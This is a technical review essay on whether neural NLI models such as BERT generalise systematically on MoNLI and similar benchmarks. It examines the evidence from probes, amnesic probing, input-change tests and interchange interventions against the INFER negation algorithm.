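MoNLI doesn't fit neatly on Hadley's scale of systematicity, but it probably requires little more than weak systematicity. All of MoNLI's swapped words appear in SNLI's training data, many of them presumably in the same positions, and only the negation is new.

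SCAN and COGS are two of the best-known tests. SCAN, which Lake and Baroni introduced in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017), has 20,910 commands, such as "look opposite left twice", made from 13 words. A model must translate each command into a series of actions. In COGS (Kim and Linzen, 2020), a model translates English sentences into logical formulas. *Do Neural Models Learn Systematicity of Monotonicity Inference in Natural Language?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2020) and *Probing Linguistic Systematicity* (Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell, 2020) hold out parts of inference problems.

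| Test | Held out | Example in training | Example in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, new verb | a verb in combination with other words | "jump", "walk twice" | "jump twice" |
| COGS, lexical | a noun in a new role | "A hedgehog ate the cake" | "The baby liked the hedgehog" |
| COGS, structural | a kind of phrase in a new role | "Noah ate the cake on the plate" | "The pizza in the oven burned" |
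| Yanaka and colleagues (2020) | a pairing of quantifier and edit | "some small dogs" to "some dogs"; "several dogs" to "several animals" | "several small dogs" to "several dogs" |
| Goodwin and colleagues | the nouns and verbs themselves | "all pigs sleep", "some pigs don't sleep" | "all blickets wug", "some blickets don't wug" |

Recurrent networks were almost perfect on a random split of SCAN but very poor on the new verb and on action sequences longer than those in training, as Hupkes and colleagues summarise in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019). Vegner and colleagues classify the new-verb split as a test of strong systematicity without embedding, while the random split probably tests only weak systematicity. Bastings and colleagues argued in *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) that success on SCAN, even on the harder splits, does not necessarily require strong generalisation.

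COGS tests new uses of words separately from new sentence structures. Transformers score close to 100 per cent on many of its lexical cases but, in the original version, scored zero when phrases like "the pizza in the oven", which appeared only as objects in training, were used as subjects. This was partly because COGS numbers its variables by word position, so the training data never paired such phrases with low-numbered variables. Wu and colleagues found in 2023 that adding filler words such as "um" and moving phrases to the front of sentences raised the score from 0 to 20.5 per cent. A model can therefore fail COGS for reasons that have little to do with composing meanings.

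Yanaka and colleagues (2020) designed a split that is closer to MoNLI. They trained models on one quantifier with all seven kinds of edit, and on all eight quantifiers with one kind of edit, then tested the remaining combinations. BERT scored about 75 per cent, while two recurrent networks were near chance. BERT reached 100 per cent when training also included all the edits for two more quantifiers, one upward monotone and one downward.

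BERT's accuracy fell markedly from that perfect score when both sentences began with an extra adverb, as in "Slowly, several small dogs ran", although the adverb doesn't affect the inference. After training on sentences with at most one embedded clause, BERT scored 75.2 per cent on sentences with two, 55.0 per cent with three and 49.9 per cent with four. When it trained only on sentences with two embedded clauses, it scored at chance on simpler ones. Those simpler sentences would be easier for an algorithm that works outwards from the edited phrase, so BERT had evidently learned something tied to the sentence patterns in its training data.

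Goodwin and colleagues used the least familiar words of any of these tests. They trained four recurrent and convolutional networks on an artificial language, then tested them with familiar quantifiers and negation but new nouns and verbs, whose vectors were random and untrained. "All blickets wug" and "some blickets don't wug" can't both be true or both be false, whatever "blicket" and "wug" mean, so a model needs to understand only the quantifiers and negation to work out how the sentences are related. On new sentences with trained words, the networks scored 93 to 96 per cent. On pairs like the blicket example, where each sentence is the exact negation of the other, they scored 24 to 91 per cent after training on the smaller dataset and 74 to 86 per cent after training on the larger one.

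Goodwin and colleagues also measured how much the scores varied from one set of invented words to another. The sets had the same structure, so a model with a general rule should do equally well on all of them. For these negation pairs, the standard deviation between sets was 10 to 20 points. A patchwork would produce this kind of variation, and an average can hide it. The same measurement would be informative for MoNLI, but the test set would need many more words.

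### Pretraining and the meaning of "unseen"

A designer who trains a model from scratch knows everything it has seen, but this is much harder with a pretrained model. BERT's pretraining text includes Wikipedia and a large collection of books, which must contain negated sentences about dogs and buildings. The MoNLI split guarantees only that BERT saw no negated examples with those swapped words during fine-tuning on NMoNLI. This guarantee is still useful because ordinary text does not come with entailment labels.

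The problem is worse for models trained on much of the web, since their training data may include the benchmark or close variants of it. A high score could then reflect recall. Even without leakage, pretraining can make a hard test easier. As Moisio and colleagues describe, Jabbar and colleagues showed in 2025 that pretrained models have no trouble with the COGS phrases that models trained from scratch fail on. The pretraining data contained many subjects like "the pizza in the oven", though not the test sentences themselves.

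Vegner and colleagues conclude that claims of strong systematicity may have to be limited to models that researchers train themselves. However, these models are usually tiny and may not behave like large ones. Invented words are a partial alternative, since a model cannot have memorised facts about them. For example, a version of MoNLI could state that every blicket is a wug and then test inferences with and without "not". The word pairs would be new to the model, but it might still have seen the same pattern of reasoning many times in training.

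A third option is to measure what a pretrained model can do before fine-tuning and then vary the fine-tuning data. This shows which additions improve the score, even if the pretraining data is not fully known.

### From architecture to training data

In their 2023 paper *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni concluded that an ordinary kind of network could generalise much as people do if its training gave it practice at doing so. They used meta-learning, in which a network practises on many small tasks instead of one large one. The meanings of the words changed from task to task, so the network had to work them out from a few examples each time. The paper helped to change the view that the early failures on SCAN and COGS reflected limits of neural networks in general.

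Newer work suggests that varied training data helps even without meta-learning. In September 2026, Moisio and colleagues re-examined the COGS phrases that small transformers fail to recognise as subjects. They suspected that the models had seen too few kinds of noun phrase to learn that noun phrases can replace one another, so they added other kinds to the training data, but never the tested combination. Each row below includes the additions from the rows above it.

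| Training data | Accuracy on the held-out subjects (%) |
|---|---|
| Original kinds of noun phrase | 1.7 |
| With phrases like "a dog eating a bone" as subjects | 6.2 |
| With the same phrases as objects too | 16.8 |
| With adjectives | 26.0 |
| With relative clauses | 55.4 |
| With plurals | 69.3 |
| With more verb tenses | 73.3 |
| With two artificial kinds of noun phrase | 92.4 |

The amount of data does not explain the improvement, because the first row already includes 60 per cent more sentences than the original dataset, the extra ones made by swapping words. The verb tenses are a further control because they add variety, but not to noun phrases. They produce a gain of four points, which is well within the variation between training runs.

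The researchers then created 120 versions of SCAN, independently varying the number of verbs and of two kinds of larger structure. Accuracy on a new verb or structure rose from 0 to 3 per cent with little variety of the relevant kind to roughly 60 to 90 per cent with a lot. This contradicts the earlier conclusion that transformers are inherently worse at recombining structures than words. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) similarly found in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that the diversity of the data mattered for vision models, but its quantity alone did not.

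*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, November 2026) gives a reason to be less optimistic about some high scores. The researchers trained small transformers to apply a sequence of functions to a string of letters. Some different sequences always produce the same output. For example, picking out the most frequent letter and sorting letters alphabetically give the same result in either order, because a single letter is already sorted. A model that has learned one sequence can then answer for the other without composing anything.

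Pruthi and colleagues compared direct models, which learn only from final answers, with step-by-step models, which also learn to write out each intermediate result. In their strictest test, the functions were random letter substitutions, chosen so that no two sequences of functions had the same overall effect. Direct models scored zero on new sequences, even those with only two functions, while step-by-step models were almost perfect. On a second set of functions, direct models' scores rose from near zero to between 70 and 80 per cent as the share of test sequences with the same overall effect as a training sequence rose from none to all.

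Partial overlap also affects accuracy. In their main analysis, the researchers grouped two sequences together if they gave the same output for as little as 1 per cent of inputs. When they required 95 per cent agreement, direct models scored 84 per cent on a split meant to have no overlap, because many near-equivalent sequences were in both the training and test sets. Step-by-step models lose accuracy when functions appear in positions that were rare or absent in training.

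The effect of equivalent sequences also appears in a larger model, Llama 3 8B, which Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned to predict the output of short programs. Its accuracy rose substantially when the training data included other programs that computed the same function, and only slightly otherwise. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern, so the model was not just associating names with answers. But real programs differ in many ways at once, and the researchers do not claim that equivalence explains the whole gap.

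They propose counting a test combination as unseen only if its overall effect is new, not merely its sequence of parts. By that standard, the MoNLI split is fairly undemanding. The training examples already show "not" reversing a lexical relation in both directions, and the test applies the same function to other words. BERT is also a direct model in this experiment, meaning that it outputs a label without writing down the lexical relation, so we can't tell from its answers alone whether it computed *lexrel* on the way.

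## Probes and the removal of information

Probes look for *lexrel* in BERT's internal vectors instead of its answers. Researchers train and use one of these small classifiers as follows:

1. They run the model on many labelled examples without changing its weights.
2. For each example, they save the vector at one location, such as the hypothesis word at layer 3.
3. They train the classifier to predict *lexrel* from the saved vectors.
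4. They measure its accuracy, preferably on vectors from other examples.

The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Geometrically, fitting the probe is a search for a direction in the vector space along which "forward" and "reverse" examples separate.

### Selectivity

A probe can be accurate because of what it learned during its own training. If a vector identifies the word "flowers", for example, the probe could learn that flowers are usually the more specific item. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a powerful enough probe can learn any task from a vector that preserves all of the input.

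They measure this with a control task, which gives each distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe has to identify each word and memorise its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy of the same kind of probe on the control task.

Suppose a small probe for *lexrel* is right on 92 of 100 test vectors, and on 60 of 100 in the control task, so its selectivity is 32 points. A larger probe gets 95 right on the real task and 90 on the control task, so its selectivity is 5 points. The larger probe is more accurate, but we learn less about the model from it because it could have memorised most of its answers. With two equally common labels, guessing gives 50 per cent on the control task, so selectivity can't go much above 50 points.

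Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast when they read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model that preceded BERT. A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, so its selectivity was 4.5 points, compared with 26.0 for the linear probe. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second, perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first.

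Selectivity has its own weaknesses. It assumes that the vectors contain nothing that helps with the random labels, but a vector that clearly identifies a word makes those labels easier to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.5 per cent on such a control task, which made it look unselective and contradicted the study's other evidence. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, found almost no selectivity for quantifiers and negation, because a probe can easily memorise random labels for so few words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, therefore treats low selectivity as a sign that we cannot tell what the probe is using, not as evidence that the information is absent.

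Researchers can also design a control to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to a correct answer when patched in. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by recognising only a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

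### The MoNLI probes

Geiger and colleagues probed the BERT model they had fine-tuned on NMoNLI. They chose three tokens (the opening marker and the two swapped words) at each of the 12 layers, giving 36 locations. At each location, they trained one linear probe with four hidden units to predict *lexrel* and another to predict INFER's final answer.

The probes for *lexrel* had high accuracy and selectivity at 34 of the 36 locations, all except the opening marker at layers 1 and 2. The probes for the answer succeeded at 32 locations, failing only on the opening marker at layers 1 to 4. At layers 3 and 4, then, the probes could recover the lexical relation from the marker's vector but not yet the answer. INFER would produce this order, since it finds *lexrel* first and then reverses it if necessary.

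This is weak evidence for INFER. The opening marker is the same in every example, so its vector contains no information about a particular example until it receives some from the other tokens. Some delay is therefore likely whatever procedure the model follows. A model that looks up memorised answers must also combine information about the two words before it can answer, and a probe could decode *lexrel* from their identities. The other 24 locations don't fit a simple sequence either, because the swapped words' vectors contain information about both *lexrel* and the answer from layer 1 onwards.

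The probes' design adds to the doubt. Geiger and colleagues trained and evaluated them on all of MoNLI, so the probes did not have to handle new words. Their control task assigned random labels to inputs. If each example got its own label, a probe that had learned "flowers is usually the more specific word" would do well on the real task and badly on the control, so it would look highly selective even though it relied on memorised facts about individual words. A stricter control would give every example with the same word pair the same random label.

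The researchers say only that the results are compatible with INFER. Even a perfect probe would show that the vectors correlate with *lexrel*, but not whether BERT uses that information to answer.

### Readable but unused

Information that a probe can decode from a network may have no effect on the network's output. Geiger, Lu and colleagues built a very small network that adds three digits, *i*, *j* and *k*. Its three internal units hold *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero.

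For the input 1, 2, 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. The network never uses the first unit, so changing its value from 3 to 9 leaves the output at 6. Yet a probe on that unit would read *i* + *j* perfectly, and a probe on the third would read *k* perfectly. Together, these results would seem to confirm that the network adds the first two digits and then adds the third.

Trained networks also carry information they don't need. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained NLI models on 69,652 MNLI examples in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help to predict the label. They then trained the same kinds of model on the same number of examples with mixed tenses, and probed both versions for tense. For one recurrent network, the probe scored 82.8 per cent after past-tense training and 82.9 per cent after mixed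 training, while guessing would score 50 per cent. The verbs in the probe's test data did not occur in its training data, so it could not have memorised them.

Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, the scores fell to 63.1 and 63.8 per cent, still above chance and almost equal. BERT's pretraining could have the same effect on MoNLI, supplying vectors from which a probe can decode that flowers are plants, whether or not the fine-tuned model uses that fact.

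Ravichander and colleagues also created an artificial task in which one string of letters "entails" another if both begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The letter was irrelevant to the answer, but a probe could detect it in the network's vectors well above chance. Networks with smaller vectors retained less of this information. The experiments used older networks, not transformers, but they show that a probe's ability to detect information does not imply that the network uses it. The researchers suggest that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success.

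### Deleting what the probe reads

If a model uses a piece of information, deleting it should change the model's behaviour. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a method:

1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Remove from every vector the component along the directions that the probe uses.
3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors, and repeat until no probe does noticeably better than always giving the most common label.
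4. Pass the changed vectors to the rest of the model and measure how its output changes.

For a probe with a single weight vector *w*, the second step replaces a vector *h* with *h* − (*w*·*h* / *w*·*w*)*w*. If *w* is (1, 0), then (3, 5) becomes (0, 5). The probe now gives every vector the same score, and the part of each vector at right angles to *w* stays the same.

Deleting any part of a vector may do damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. They applied both removals to BERT's last layer and had BERT predict each word with that word visible in the input. Before either removal, BERT's accuracy was about 94 per cent.

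| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word prediction after removal (%) | After removing random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation, such as subject | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of name, such as person | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
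| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The clearest evidence that BERT uses a property comes from the 12 parts of speech. Removing information about them lowered its score by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than five. Phrase boundaries were also easy for a probe to detect, but removing them did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removal.

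The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret, because the method deleted all but 30 of the 768 directions, and deleting as many at random was nearly as destructive. In a second control, the researchers gave the correct value of the deleted property back to the model and retrained its final step. Accuracy returned to between 92 and 98 per cent for the other properties but only 73.8 per cent for grammatical relations, so the deletion had evidently removed other information that BERT needed. When BERT had to predict hidden words, as in pretraining, the same repair restored accuracy to only 20.5 per cent, compared with 57.0 per cent before the deletion.

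### Reading word relations and context separately

*Decomposing Natural Logic Inferences for Neural NLI* (Rozanova, Ferreira and colleagues, 2021) applied these methods to a task close to MoNLI. Its dataset, NLI-XY, was built by inserting word pairs, many from MoNLI, into sentence contexts from MED and HELP. Each example has one label for the monotonicity of the context and another for the relation between the words, with "unrelated" as one option. Together, the two labels determine whether the premise entails the hypothesis.

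The probes predicted monotonicity and the word relation from the last-layer vectors of the two inserted words. This was a stricter test than the MoNLI probes because the training and test data shared no contexts or word pairs. The control tasks were also stricter because they assigned the same random label to all examples that shared a word pair, or to all that shared a context. Always choosing the most common label would score about 51 per cent for monotonicity and 40 per cent for the word relation.

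| Model and training data | Monotonicity probe (%) | Word-relation probe (%) | Model's accuracy on NLI-XY (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI | 59 | 84 | 59.0 |
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI and HELP | 84 | 76 | 80.7 |
| BART-large, MNLI | 70 | 64 | 60.6 |
| BART-large, MNLI and HELP | 73 | 70 | 79.3 |
| BERT-base, SNLI | 73 | 51 | 49.1 |
| BERT-base, SNLI and HELP | 73 | 51 | 44.8 |

RoBERTa fits the researchers' conclusion that models do better when monotonicity is easier to recover from their vectors. Without HELP, probes recovered the word relation from its vectors but little about the context, as one would expect of a model that ignores "not". The other models fit less well. BART's task score rose by almost 19 points, but its monotonicity probe score rose by only three. Probes recovered monotonicity better from BERT's vectors than from those of the original RoBERTa, yet BERT did worse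 on the task.

### When deletion changes nothing

In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023), the researchers tried to find out whether the models use these features. They applied amnesic probing to the opening marker's vector in the last layer, which goes directly into the classifier that produces the answer. They deleted the word relation, monotonicity, the combination of the two, and finally the entailment label itself. These are the results for RoBERTa with HELP, which started at 79.8 per cent on NLI-XY:

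| Deleted information | Probe before (%) | Probe after (%) | Model's accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word relation | 80.6 | 40.2 | 79.9 |
| Monotonicity | 87.7 | 41.4 | 79.7 |
| Both together | 64.5 | 20.5 | 80.1 |
| Entailment label | 78.1 | 40.6 | 78.2 |

The deletion must have been incomplete, because the last row shows a classifier still giving correct labels, which it couldn't do if its input no longer contained any information about them. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that RoBERTa uses neither of the features that determine the right answer, although Elazar and colleagues' reasoning about phrase boundaries would lead to that conclusion.

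Rozanova and colleagues suspect that the vectors hold many redundant copies of the information and that the method removes too few directions when a property has only two or three values. They discount the possibility that a non-linear trace survived, because the models' final classifier is linear. But a linear classifier that still gets 78 per cent right is a successful linear probe for the label. Either the trained probes missed directions that the classifier uses, or the classifier is not purely linear. The same doubt applies to the earlier study, which removed few directions for phrase boundaries, also a two-valued property.

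An increase in accuracy can be just as misleading. For BERT with HELP, deleting both features raised accuracy from 45.8 to 59.4 per cent. About 59 per cent of NLI-XY examples are not entailments, so BERT may have begun to answer "no entailment" almost every time. Deleting the entailment label did lower one RoBERTa variant's accuracy by 16.5 points, but deleting both features lowered it by less than two.

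The researchers then reversed the operation, keeping only the directions that the probes had found, which they call mnestic probing. Accuracy rose quickly as they added directions for the entailment label or the two features combined, and nearly as quickly for the word relation. Adding directions for monotonicity raised accuracy little faster than adding random ones. This is evidence that the model uses the word relation to reach its final answer, but it is not conclusive, because the directions may also carry correlated information. As few as three random directions could match the full model's accuracy or fall far short of it, so a comparison with a single random choice means little.

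### Changing the input instead

Another way to test whether a model uses a feature is to change the feature in the text instead of in the vectors. Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, compared models' answers before and after a change of word pair or context. Some changes should reverse the answer. For example, "there's a cat on the pc" entails "there's a cat on the machine", but "there's a cat on the tree" does not entail "there's a cat on the fruit tree". Other changes should make no difference. "There are no students yet" entails "there are no first-year students yet", and the entailment still holds when "students" is replaced with "people" and "first-year students" with "women".

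The researchers made 22,640 word-pair changes of the first kind and 25,960 of the second. A perfect model would change its answer in all of the first group and none of the second.

| Model | Answer changed when it should (%) | Answer changed when it should not (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, SNLI | 35.0 | 34.1 |
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI | 61.3 | 34.3 |
| RoBERTa-large, MNLI and HELP | 75.4 | 27.6 |
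| BART-large, MNLI and HELP | 76.6 | 26.8 |

BERT changed its answer about equally often in both groups, so its responses depended little on the relation between the words. Training on HELP made RoBERTa respond better to that relation, even though the same training had made the relation slightly harder to detect with the earlier probes.

The study also included 14,270 changes of context that should have reversed the answer and 20,910 that should not have. Models trained only on general NLI data usually failed to change their answers when the monotonicity changed. Even a RoBERTa model trained on four large datasets had this problem, so more data alone did not fix it. RoBERTa and BART changed their answers in these cases much more often after training on HELP, although their accuracy on SNLI fell by about 20 points.

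These tests measure effects on behaviour without relying on a probe to find the right directions. They don't show where in the network the effect arises, and they can't rule out every rival solution. A model that ignores "not" could still respond well to changes of word pair, so the context tests are needed too. *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (2023), an earlier version of the study, suggests that RoBERTa without HELP ignores "not" in this way, answering "entailment" whenever the premise has the more specific word.

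Deletion has a further drawback as a test for INFER inside the network. INFER makes no prediction when *lexrel* has no value, so it gives little basis for interpreting a change in BERT's answer. If *lexrel* switches from "forward" to "reverse", however, INFER predicts that the answer will switch too. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) draws the same distinction between removing encoded information and modifying it. An interchange intervention modifies the information by replacing a vector with one from an example where *lexrel* has the other value.

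## Interchange interventions on the negation algorithm

In the lecture slides *Inducing Interpretable Causal Structures in Neural Networks*, Potts (2022) demonstrates such a replacement on a tiny network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. One internal unit holds *z*. Two others each hold *x* + *y*, but the network uses only one of them to compute the output.

On the input 1, 3, 5, both copies of *x* + *y* hold 4 and the output is 9. On 4, 5, 6, both hold 9 and the output is 15. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1, 3, 5 again and overwrites the 4 in the used copy with the 9 from 4, 5, 6. The output becomes 14. An algorithm that adds *x* and *y* and then adds *z* would give the same output after the same change, since 9 + 5 = 14. Overwriting the unused copy leaves the output at 9.

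This operation is called an interchange intervention. The network runs on one input, the base, and the replacement value comes from another input, the source. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced MoNLI and applied this method to BERT and INFER in a paper they first circulated as *Modular Representation Underlies Systematic Generalization in Neural Natural Language Inference Models*.

### The condition BERT has to meet

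To compare a network with an algorithm in this way, researchers need to know what the algorithm would do if one of its variables had a different value. Geiger and colleagues credit Thomas Icard with the insight that algorithms like INFER can serve as causal models, which researchers can use to work this out. INFER has one variable, *lexrel*, so that is the only one to change.

Let *i* be the base and *j* the source, both of them MoNLI examples. Write INFER(*i* ← *j*) for INFER's output on *i* when *lexrel* takes the value it has for *j*. The base still determines whether "not" is present. This gives:

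- INFER(*i* ← *j*) = INFER(*i*) if *i* and *j* have the same lexical relation.
- INFER(*i* ← *j*) = the reverse of INFER(*i*) if they have different ones.

For BERT, a location *L* is a particular layer above a particular token. Write BERT(*i* ← *j*) for BERT's answer on *i* when the vector at *L* comes from its run on *j*. If BERT stores *lexrel* at *L* and uses it to answer, then for every ordered pair of examples in a set *S*:

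INFER(*i* ← *j*) = BERT(*i* ← *j*)

The order matters because using *i* as the base and *j* as the source is a different experiment from the reverse. The condition also covers the case where *i* and *j* are the same example. The intervention then changes nothing, so BERT only has to label the example correctly.

### One pair worked through

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with shortened sentences. The base input has the premise "this not tree" and the hypothesis "this not elm", and the source input has the premise "a pug runs" and the hypothesis "a dog runs".

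1. In the base, the premise has the more general word, so *lexrel* is "reverse". "Not" turns this into "forward", and the answer is entailment, since anything that is not a tree is not an elm.
2. In the source, the premise has the more specific word, so *lexrel* is "forward". There is no "not", so the answer is again entailment.
3. The researcher runs INFER on the base but sets *lexrel* to "forward". The "not" in the base reverses it, so the output is neutral.
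4. The researcher runs BERT on the source and saves the vector at layer 3 above "dog". BERT then runs on the base as far as layer 3, where the saved vector replaces the one above "elm". Layers 4 to 12 continue as usual.
5. BERT agrees with INFER on this ordered pair if its answer changes from entailment to neutral.

When the roles are exchanged, the trees example supplies "reverse" to the pugs example. The new base contains no "not", so INFER's answer again changes from entailment to neutral.

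Both examples started with the answer "entailment". If the vector held only BERT's final answer, either intervention would replace one "entailment" with another and change nothing. This pair can therefore distinguish a vector that holds *lexrel* from one that holds the answer. No pair from the negated half of MoNLI could, because *lexrel* and the answer always change together there.

### Seven million swaps

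The researchers considered the same 36 locations as in their probing experiment. Testing every ordered pair at one location takes 2,678², or about 7.2 million, runs. Testing them at all 36 would have taken about 258 million, too many for them to run. They therefore tried a random sample of swaps at each location, chose the most promising location (layer 3 above the swapped word in the hypothesis), and tested every pair there.

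They recorded the results as a graph. Each MoNLI example is a node, and an edge joins two examples if they satisfy the condition in both directions. A consistent subset is a clique, a set of examples that are all joined to one another. If BERT stored *lexrel* at this location for every example and always used it, all 2,678 examples would form one consistent subset.

Finding the largest clique in a graph is an NP-complete problem, for which no known method is fast on every large graph. Geiger and colleagues used a greedy search, which makes the best-looking choice at each step without reconsidering earlier ones:

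1. Start with all the examples and repeatedly remove the one with the fewest edges that involve a change in BERT's answer, until every remaining example has at least a minimum number of them.
2. Repeatedly remove the example with the fewest edges of any kind, until the remaining examples form a clique.

They tried minimums from 1 to 10 and kept the best results. The search found four large, non-overlapping subsets of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, a total of 245, or 9 per cent of MoNLI. In the largest subset, all 9,506 ordered swaps between different examples gave the output that INFER predicts.

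### The chance baseline

To judge whether these subsets could be accidental, Geiger and colleagues compared them with a random graph of the same size, in which a coin toss decides whether each pair has an edge. The expected number of cliques with *k* members is the number of ways to choose *k* examples, multiplied by the probability that all of their pairs have edges:

C(2678, *k*) × 2^(−*k*(*k* − 1)/2)

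The formula in their appendix lacks the minus sign, but their conclusion, that the expected number is below 10⁻⁸ for any size above 20, is correct only with it. The corrected formula gives these values:

| Size of subset | Expected number in a random graph |
|---|---|
| 17 | about 575 |
| 18 | 0.65 |
| 21 | 10⁻¹¹ |
| 37 | 10⁻¹¹⁷ |
| 98 | 10⁻¹²⁵⁰ |

A random graph would therefore have a largest clique of about 18, so chance is not a plausible explanation for any of the four subsets. Choosing the best of 36 locations does not change this in practice. The baseline also somewhat overstates what chance would produce, because an edge requires success in both directions. If each swap gave a random answer, only about a quarter of pairs would have edges, and the largest clique would have about 10 members.

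The null hypothesis here is that a swap randomises BERT's answer. Rejecting it shows that the swaps have regular effects, but it doesn't show that the vector holds *lexrel*. The null hypothesis would also be rejected for a vector that BERT never uses, because swapping it would never change the answer.

### What less interesting locations would score

We can calculate the scores that other kinds of location would get if BERT labelled every example correctly before any swap. As before, let *r* be 1 if the premise has the more specific word and *n* be 1 if "not" is present, so the label is entailment exactly when *r* and *n* differ. After a swap, INFER's prediction uses the source's *r* and the base's *n*.

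Suppose first that BERT doesn't use the vector. Its answer after the swap still depends on the base's *r* and *n*, so it matches INFER's prediction exactly when the two examples have the same *r*. Each value of *r* occurs in half of MoNLI's examples, so there would be two consistent subsets of 1,339 examples, each more than 13 times as large as the largest one that Geiger and colleagues found.

They therefore required each subset to contain both lexical relations, so that some swaps in a consistent subset must change the answer. Swapping a vector the model doesn't use never changes the answer, so the swap fails on every pair with different relations, and no consistent subset can contain both.

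A vector that holds only the final answer is harder to exclude. After the swap, BERT gives the source's answer, which depends on the source's *r* and *n*. This matches INFER's prediction exactly when the two examples agree on whether "not" is present. The vector would therefore pass the test on every pair within the 1,202 negated examples and every pair within the 1,476 plain ones, and fail on every mixed pair. Each subset contains both lexical relations, and about half of the swaps within it change the answer. To separate *lexrel* from the answer, a subset must include both negated and plain examples.

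A mixed subset is still not enough to rule out that the vector holds only the presence of "not". If it did, the answer after a swap would combine the base's *r* with the source's *n*, which matches INFER's prediction exactly when both examples have the same label. The pair with the trees and the pugs cannot rule this out because both examples are entailments. Removing the negation from the trees example would change its answer to neutral, just as changing *lexrel* does.

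| What the vector holds | Pairs that pass | Largest consistent subset | Largest with both lexical relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *lexrel* | all | 2,678 | 2,678 |
| Nothing that BERT uses | same lexical relation | 1,339 | none |
| Only the final answer | both negated or both plain | 1,476 | 1,476 |
| Only the presence of "not" | same label | 1,339 | 1,339 |

A subset that excludes all three alternatives needs both lexical relations, both labels, and both negated and plain examples. Three examples can meet these requirements, such as "a pug runs" to "a dog runs", the same pair reversed, and the negated trees example.

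Some of the 36 candidate locations are of these less interesting kinds. BERT computes its answer only from the opening marker's vector in the last layer, so the last-layer vectors above the swapped words have no effect. If BERT labelled most of the negated examples correctly, as its 90 per cent on the held-out words suggests, swaps at the last-layer marker should have produced a consistent subset of around a thousand examples. Geiger and colleagues write that they chose the location whose graph "exhibited the most clustering", but they don't define clustering or explain why the last-layer marker did not come first. In any case, the size of a consistent subset does not reliably show which location holds *lexrel*.

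### What the largest subset contains

The appendix diagrams the swapped words in the 98 examples, and Potts reproduces the diagram in the slides. The table below counts the 95 legible word pairs, grouped by the more general word. These pairs include 13 of the 69 general words in MoNLI. Geiger and colleagues call the general words hyponyms, but words such as "insect" and "location" are the hypernyms in their pairs. The last column comes from the appendix's count of all 1,202 negated examples, also grouped by general word.

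| General word | Pairs with the specific word in the premise | Pairs with the general word in the premise | Negated examples in MoNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| location | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| insect | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| thing | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| instrument | 7 | 0 | 100 |
| object | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| artist | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| person | 0 | 22 | 198 |
| dog | 0 | 7 | 88 |
| tree | 0 | 4 | 52 |
| liquid | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| water | 0 | 2 | 0 |
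| woman | 0 | 2 | 58 |
| berry | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **51** | **44** | |

Eight of the general words never occur in negated examples, so the 53 pairs that contain them must be plain. In 44 of these pairs, the premise has the specific word and the label is entailment. In the other nine, the premise has the general word and the label is neutral. The subset therefore has plain examples with both relations and both labels, which rules out the possibility that the vector is unused or holds only whether "not" is present.

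This result doesn't necessarily exclude a vector that holds only the answer. The other 42 pairs could be negated or plain, and the diagram doesn't mark which. A single negated example among them would rule out that possibility. If there are none, and the three unreadable pairs are plain too, the whole subset lies within PMoNLI, where *lexrel* and the answer are always the same. The published evidence doesn't settle this. The probes don't help either, since they recovered both *lexrel* and the answer from the hypothesis word's vector at every layer.

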